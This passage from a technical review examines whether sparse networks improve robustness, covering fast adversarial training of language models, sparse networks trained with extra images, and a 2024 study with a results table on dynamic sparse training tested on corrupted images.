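Adversarial training also helps language models resist small changes to text, and the claimed savings there are larger. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* reports training 7 to 13 times as fast as other adversarial methods, with comparable or better robustness. The method removes whole attention heads and neurons, so ordinary hardware can achieve such a speed-up.

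The result does not carry over easily to image classifiers. The language models start from pretrained weights and need only brief further training, whereas the image classifiers here start from random weights and train for up to 200 epochs. A fast method for short training runs therefore provides no evidence about robust overfitting that sets in after a hundred epochs. The checklist also applies only in part, because the 8/255 limit and AutoAttack have no direct equivalent for text.

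### Generated images and weight averaging

Neither these studies nor the S2AP study, which used weight perturbation in fine-tuning, compared sparse and dense networks that were both trained on generated images with weight averaging, tuned equally and tested with AutoAttack. The closest evidence is older and less favourable to sparsity. BSR-Net and its dense counterpart both had 500,000 extra real images, but BSR-Net's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity was still 3.3 points less robust under AutoAttack. A network with a tenth of the weights has less capacity to learn from the extra images.

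### Robustness to damaged images

Robustness can also mean a classifier's ability to recognize what is in photographs that are blurred, noisy or taken in fog. Nobody chooses this damage to fool a particular network, so a network can handle it fairly well without adversarial training.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, trained networks in the ordinary way on clean images and tested them on damaged ones. They compared a dense network with three dynamic sparse methods, RigL, MEST and GraNet, on each of nine combinations of data set and architecture, including two for video. MEST and GraNet start with extra connections and reduce the number during training. The table gives accuracy on damaged images for some of these comparisons.

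| Data set and network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40% | 73.32 | 73.64 | 73.47 | 73.32 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65 | 52.56 | 52.56 | 51.78 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38 | 38.70 | 38.64 | 38.72 |
| ImageNet, DeiT (a transformer) | 10% | 54.68 | 54.73 | 55.15 | 54.94 |
| UCF101 video, 3D ResNet-50 | 10% | 51.14 | 52.71 | 53.00 | 53.57 |

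Across the nine combinations, the sparse networks did better in 26 of 27 comparisons and tied in one, although Wu and colleagues count all 27 as wins. The average gain was about half a point on images and two points on video. The consistency of the gains is more impressive than their size, which on ImageNet is mostly less than half a point.

The gains were largest for severe noise. On ImageNet, MEST improved accuracy by nearly 25% in relative terms at the highest level of two kinds of noise, so an accuracy of 8% would rise to about 10%.

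To look for a reason, Wu and colleagues filtered the test images. Removing high frequencies blurs away fine detail, and removing low frequencies leaves little more than outlines. The sparse networks lost less accuracy than the dense ones when high frequencies were removed, and about as much when low frequencies were removed. This suggests that the sparse networks depend less on fine detail, which pixel noise damages most.

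The study has a dense baseline with the same architecture, but the checklist does not apply because the study involved no attacker and no adversarial training. Ordinarily trained networks have almost no robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so a one-point gain on blurred or noisy images is not evidence of how they would perform under that attack, or of how an adversarially trained network changes late in training. The useful sparsity levels also differ. Wu and colleagues found their benefit mostly between 10% and 50% sparsity. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with Flying Bird+ at 40% sparsity overfitted slightly more than the dense one, and overfitting clearly decreased only at about 80%. The mechanism that helps lightly pruned networks with noisy photographs is therefore probably not the one that reduces robust overfitting in heavily pruned networks.
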